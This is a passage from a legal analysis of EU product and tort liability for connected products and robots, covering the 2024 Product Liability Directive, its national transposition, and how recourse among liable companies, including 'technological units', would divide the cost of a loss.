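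The directive's rules on components help her more. A manufacturer is liable for defects in its own product and in any component that it integrated into the product or connected to it, or that someone else connected with its consent. Components include software and related services, which are digital services that the product needs to perform one of its functions. A agreed by contract to connect its alarm to B's system and D's platform. On a literal reading, both are components of the alarm, so A is liable whether the defect was in the alarm, the system or the platform. E's internet connection would hardly count, because A neither supplied nor approved it.

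The presumptions in article 10 also help the claimant. A court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage. An alarm that stays silent during a burglary seems a good example. A can rebut the presumption, but blaming D's platform would not help if the platform is a component of A's product. When judging whether the alarm was defective, the court must also consider its failure to prevent the damage it was meant to prevent, and the foreseeable effects of products connected to it, which should cover the mismatched message formats.

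So the directive may let the owner recover everything from A without knowing which part failed. Her position is weaker if only D is solvent. A component's manufacturer is liable only if its own component was defective, and it is doubtful whether a court would treat A's alarm as a component of D's platform. Another presumption applies where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but the claimant must still show that a defect is likely. One chance in three is not enough if "likely" means more likely than not. Finding 29 would have let her claim the whole sum from D.

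The directive also covers fewer losses and fewer people. It compensates for death, injury, damaged or destroyed property, and the loss of private data. A smashed door is clearly damaged property, but stolen jewellery may be neither damaged nor destroyed, so most of the €90,000 could fall outside the directive. (The burglar's own responsibility does not reduce the manufacturer's liability.) A company cannot claim at all, and nobody can claim for property used only for business, so a jeweller with the same alarm in her shop would have to rely on national law. The patient with the severed artery would also have to rely on national law if she sued the hospital.

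Member states could still adopt finding 29 for claims based on fault or contract. They probably could not add it to product liability, because the directive forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own unless it provides otherwise.

EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many have been slow. At least four national parliaments have passed the necessary laws. Hungary adopted its law in December 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*. Lithuania and Croatia followed in June and July 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, which counted twelve more states with draft laws and seven that had only taken first steps. Germany was one of the twelve, and the Bundestag passed its act in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung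 des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). In Austria, consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

A directive does not by itself create obligations between private parties. Until Austria transposes it into national law, an Austrian homeowner must rely on the existing statute, which the courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as the statute's wording allows. Wherever she lives, the 1985 rules will still govern an alarm placed on the market before 9 December 2026.

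## Dividing the cost among those who are liable

Once the victim has her money, she no longer needs to know whose part failed, but whoever paid her does. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies dealt with the payer's claim in finding 31, which has three steps:

1. The victim can collect her whole loss from any of the people liable for it.
2. The person who paid can claim from each of the others only that person's own share.
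3. If some of the others form a unit of cooperating providers, the payer can claim the unit's combined share from any one of them.

The experts took the first two steps from existing law, which they saw no reason to depart from. They added the third step themselves, and in their explanation they limit it to payers who are outside the unit and have paid more than their own share.

The Expert Group added the unit rule because the payer faces much the same difficulty as the victim did. Suppose a delivery robot runs into a cyclist, who collects her €100,000 loss from the firm that maintained the robot. The firm knows what its own mechanic did wrong, but it doesn't have the source code or the cloud provider's server records, and the companies that hold them have little reason to share them. It may be able to show that the robot's control system was 60% responsible, but not how much of that was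 due to the hardware, the software or the cloud service. With several recourse, the firm has to prove each company's share, whereas under the unit rule it has to prove only the 60%, so the rule would help even if every company could pay.

### One insolvent provider

The group's own illustration uses the same three companies. A hardware producer has separate contracts with a software provider and a cloud provider. All three contributed to the damage, and someone else has paid the victim. The experts gave no figures, so suppose the maintenance firm is 40% responsible, the hardware producer 30%, the software provider 20% and the cloud provider 10%. Suppose also that the software provider is insolvent.

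If recourse is strictly several, the firm recovers €30,000 from the hardware producer and €10,000 from the cloud provider, and bears the remaining €60,000 itself. Under the unit rule, it can claim €60,000 from either of them and bears €40,000.

Article 9:102 of the Principles of European Tort Law, which the experts cited for the ordinary rule, produces an intermediate result. Each tortfeasor owes the payer only its own share, but if one cannot pay, the others, including the payer, divide the missing amount in proportion to their responsibility. The firm therefore bears €10,000 of the missing €20,000.

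| Recourse rule | Maintenance firm bears | Hardware producer bears | Cloud provider bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly several | €60,000 | €30,000 | €10,000 |
| Article 9:102 | €50,000 | €37,500 | €12,500 |
| Unit rule | €40,000 | €30,000 plus part of the missing €20,000 | €10,000 plus the rest of it |

German law also divides an insolvent debtor's share among the other debtors (§ 426 of the Civil Code). The experts mentioned only that recourse is normally several, which makes the payer's position look worse than it is in countries with such a rule. In those countries, the unit rule would save the firm €10,000 rather than €20,000.

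The case for this extra protection is weaker than the case for protecting the victim. The cyclist did nothing wrong, whereas the firm is liable and may have known for years who supplied the robot's software. Still, the hardware producer chose the software provider, and the firm had no say in that choice.

### The loss inside the unit

Under the unit rule, the unit's members bear the missing €20,000, but the experts did not say how to divide it among them. Suppose the maintenance firm collects its €60,000 from the cloud provider, which then claims €30,000 from the hardware producer. If recourse within the unit is strictly several, the cloud provider bears the remaining €30,000, three times its share, only because the firm chose to collect from it. If the two solvent companies divide the gap in proportion to their responsibility, the hardware producer bears €45,000 and the cloud provider €15,000,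 whichever of them paid first.

A literal reading of finding 31 gives yet another result. The members are jointly liable "to the tortfeasor seeking redress", and the finding does not say that this person must be an outsider. The cloud provider could then claim €50,000 from the hardware producer and keep its own cost at €10,000. But if the firm had collected from the hardware producer instead, the hardware producer could have claimed €30,000 from the cloud provider. The company that had not paid first would always bear the loss from the insolvency, which makes no sense. The experts' explanation avoids this by reserving the rule for claims by outsiders, and a proportional split is the sensible default for claims between members.

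### "And" or "or"

Finding 29 refers to a "commercial and technological unit", but finding 31 refers to a "commercial and/or technological unit". The difference may be deliberate. The experts used the wider phrase again in their explanation, and in their illustration they called the three companies a "commercial unit" because of their contracts, without mentioning joint marketing. However, finding 31 refers back to findings 29 and 30, where the test combines commercial and technical factors.

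The difference would matter for companies whose products work together without any agreement. Two carmakers whose vehicles coordinate right of way through a public standard depend on each other technically. If technical dependence were enough to make them a unit, each would have to cover the other's share when a third party seeks recourse, although neither chose the other or has any influence over its finances. The argument for the unit rule depends on the companies having chosen each other, so "and" is the better reading.

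### How a court would fix the shares

This section has so far taken the percentages as given, but determining them may be the hardest part in practice. Under finding 6, fault liability and strict liability would continue side by side. If a victim has claims against several people on different grounds, finding 31 applies, but it refers only to "identified shares" and includes no method for identifying them.

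Suppose a robot crashes, and its operator is strictly liable, its manufacturer is liable for a defective sensor, and the maintenance firm is liable for its mechanic's carelessness. A court that compares fault may put the whole loss on the maintenance firm, the only party shown to have been careless. A court that asks what contributed most to the crash may hold the manufacturer most responsible because of the sensor, and one that looks at control over the risk may start with the operator. Under Article 9:102, the court divides the loss as is just in view of each party's responsibility, including its degree of fault. One party may have to bear the whole loss. If the court cannot compare their responsibility, they share the loss equally.

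Equal shares are awkward when some of the parties form a unit. If nobody can tell how responsible the maintenance firm and the three providers were, the firm could owe a quarter, as one of four companies, or half, as one of two sides. The phrase "cumulative share" in finding 31 points to adding up the members' individual shares, which leaves the firm with a quarter. The providers would then pay more in total if they divided their system among more companies. (On the victim's side, the experts had worried that splitting up a system would let providers pay less.)

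Vicarious liability for a machine makes the cost harder to divide because the machine has no money to contribute. An employer can sometimes recover money from a careless employee, though many countries restrict this, but a hospital that is liable for its surgical robot under finding 18 can claim only from the manufacturer or somebody else who is also liable. If the robot had no defect and nobody was careless, the hospital bears the whole cost.

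### The operator's claim against the producer

In the experts' simplest example of recourse, the operator of a self-driving car is strictly liable for an accident and pays the victim, but the producer is also liable because a defect caused the accident. The operator, or the operator's insurer, may then pass "some or all" of the cost on to the producer. The experts did not say when the producer should bear all of it. An operator who only switched the car on has a good argument for full reimbursement, but that argument is much weaker if the operator had ignored a safety update.

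In practice the insurer will often bring this claim. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new directive on defective products, allows a person who has taken over the victim's rights by law or contract to sue the producer as the victim could have. The insurer should also benefit from the directive's rules on disclosure and presumed defects, which would considerably ease the problem of opacity.

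Finding 23 would give operators a separate claim against a producer who did not build in logging. The experts give the example of a collision between two self-driving cars that would normally exchange signals to settle which enters a lane first. The owner of one car is injured and sues Anna, the owner of the other. If Anna refuses to hand over her car's records, the court presumes that her car signalled the other to go first and then went ahead anyway. She cannot pass the cost on, because she withheld the records herself. But if her car never recorded the signals, and she has to pay for this reason alone, she can recover the money from the producer.

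Anna can claim from the producer only the extra amount she has to pay because the record is missing. Suppose the injured owner lost €40,000 and, without the presumption, the court would have made Anna pay half. Because of the presumption she pays everything, so the producer owes her €20,000. If she would have had to pay the full sum anyway, the producer owes her nothing.

The directive's rule on logging is narrower. If EU or national law requires a product to log its operation and it doesn't, the court must presume that the product is defective. That helps someone who is suing the producer, but she must still show that a defect caused the crash, and the failure to log would not have caused it. Finding 23 avoids this problem because the operator's loss comes from the lack of evidence.

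### Contracts and insurance

The group expected companies to agree on much of how to divide the cost before any accident. A hardware producer that may have to pay for its software provider has good reason to agree on percentage shares, demand access to logs and insist that the provider carry insurance. If the software provider had been insured for €1 million, its insurer would probably have paid the missing €20,000. Whatever the partners agreed, the maintenance firm could still collect its €60,000 from any of them, because it never signed their contracts.

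However, a contract also reflects bargaining power. If the hardware producer is a large company, its standard terms may require a small software provider to reimburse everything the producer has to pay for both of them. A solvent software provider would then bear €50,000 instead of €20,000, even though the hardware producer was more to blame. The risk of bankruptcy limits this somewhat, because a bankrupt supplier's promise is worthless and the hardware producer would still owe the maintenance firm. But a small company can lose a great deal before it goes bankrupt, and the experts proposed no control on such terms. The European Parliament (2020) did ask the Commission to examine whether EU law should prevent clauses excluding liability, including clauses between businesses.

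Insurance would help when one of the liable parties is insolvent, and insurers are better able than a small firm to pursue recourse. If the cyclist had lost only €5,000, an expert's report on the robot's software could cost more than the maintenance firm stood to recover. Two insurers that face each other in hundreds of such cases could agree on standard percentages and skip the reports, much as French motor insurers do for ordinary collisions.

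The Expert Group did not want to make insurance compulsory for every new technology. In finding 33, it considered compulsory cover more suitable the more frequent or severe the harm and the less likely the operator can pay for it. Insurers may have no claims history to calculate a premium from, and if they refuse to offer cover, a duty to buy it effectively bans the technology. The group suggested that a cap on liability or another form of financial security might help.

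The Expert Group also wanted a compulsory insurer to have recourse against "the tortfeasor". It presumably meant other liable people, because a policy would be of little use if the insurer could always reclaim the money from its own customer. Finding 34 also provides for compensation funds for victims with unpaid claims, so a fund would not reimburse the maintenance firm for an insolvent provider's share.

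### Recourse in the Parliament's draft and the new directive

The European Parliament's 2020 draft covered recourse in more detail than finding 31, though mainly between operators. An operator could not claim from the others until the victim had received full compensation under the regulation. This would have stopped an operator that had paid part of the loss from competing with the victim for the assets of another operator that was nearly insolvent. Operators would then have shared the cost according to their degree of control over the risk.

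If one operator could not pay, "the other operators" were to bear the shortfall. This wording closely follows § 426 of the German code, under which the payer also bears part of the shortfall. But the same paragraph of the draft also uses "the other operators" to mean those from whom the payer is claiming, which would exclude the payer. If all four companies in the robot case were operators and kept the same percentages, the maintenance firm would bear €50,000 on the German reading and €40,000 on the other. The second figure matches the unit rule, but only because everyone else shares the shortfall, whether or not they work together.

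The directive leaves most of these questions to national law. The Commission's original proposal, set out in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022), left national recourse rules unaffected. Article 14 of the adopted text adds an express right for a business that has compensated the victim to claim against others liable under the directive, but "in accordance with national law". This right covers manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain. A hospital, a car owner or a firm that only repairs robots has to rely on national law or take over the victim's claim.

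Article 12's one specific rule on recourse protects small software makers. A manufacturer that builds their software into its product can agree by contract not to seek recourse from them if the software is defective. The software maker must have been a micro or small enterprise (generally fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets) when it put the software on the market. Suppose the software provider in the robot case was solvent and had such an agreement. If the hardware producer paid the cyclist, it could recover €40,000 from the maintenance firm and €10,000 from the cloud provider, and would bear the other €50,000 itself.

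The waiver takes away only the hardware producer's recourse and doesn't affect the cyclist's rights. Because it is voluntary, the start-ups that need it most may lack the bargaining power to get it.

The directive contains no unit rule. Its closest equivalent is the manufacturer's liability for components within its control. If the software and the cloud service count as components of the hardware producer's robot, a national court could reasonably hold the producer responsible for the full 60%, and the maintenance firm could recover €60,000 from it. The cloud provider would still owe only €10,000, so this would not help the maintenance firm if the hardware producer were the insolvent company.

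National legislators could still adopt the unit rule for recourse, even in product liability, because the directive lets them decide how the liable companies divide the cost among themselves. German courts already apply a similar rule to a car's driver and its keeper, treating them as a single unit with one joint share when another tortfeasor seeks recourse.
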